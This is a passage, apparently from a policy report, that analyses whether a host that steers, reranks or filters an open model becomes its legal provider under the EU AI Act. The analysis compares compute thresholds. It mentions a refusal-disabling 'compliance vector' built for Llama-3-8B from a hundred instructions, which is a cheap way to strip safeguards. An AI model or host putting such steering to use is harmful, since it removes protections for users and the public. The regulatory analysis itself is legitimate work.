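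Attestation would cover a reranker or filter only if that component also ran inside the protected area. Customers would then need to know what the attested code does, so the host would have to publish it or let a trusted auditor inspect it. Customers would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Steering under European rules on modified models

A host that changes a model enough can become legally responsible for it. The European Union's AI Act does not specify when this happens. The European Commission (2025) interprets the Act in its guidelines to mean that a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the threshold mentioned earlier, one third of the original training compute, as an indication of such a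 change.

The guidelines treat fine-tuning as one kind of modification, but their passages on modification do not mention steering, reranking or filters. For models without systemic risk, they define training compute as computation that directly contributes to updating the weights, so a steering vector uses no training compute. The definition is broader for models with systemic risk, but developers do not have to count the compute used to train a reward model.

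Even if all the computation used to build a steering vector counted toward the threshold, the total would be far below it. Xiong and colleagues built their compliance vector for Llama-3-8B from 100 harmless instructions. If each instruction had 100 tokens, processing them all once would take about 1.6 × 10^14 operations. When a company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the lowest threshold in the guidelines is a third of 10^23 operations, about 200 million times as much.

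The compute threshold is only indicative, so someone could still argue that a vector that disables refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes that argument harder, because it says companies become providers specifically when they exceed the threshold. Neither text is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

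Therefore, a host that steers a model without training it probably does not become the model's provider. It may still have duties as the provider of an AI system, which the Act regulates separately from the model inside it.
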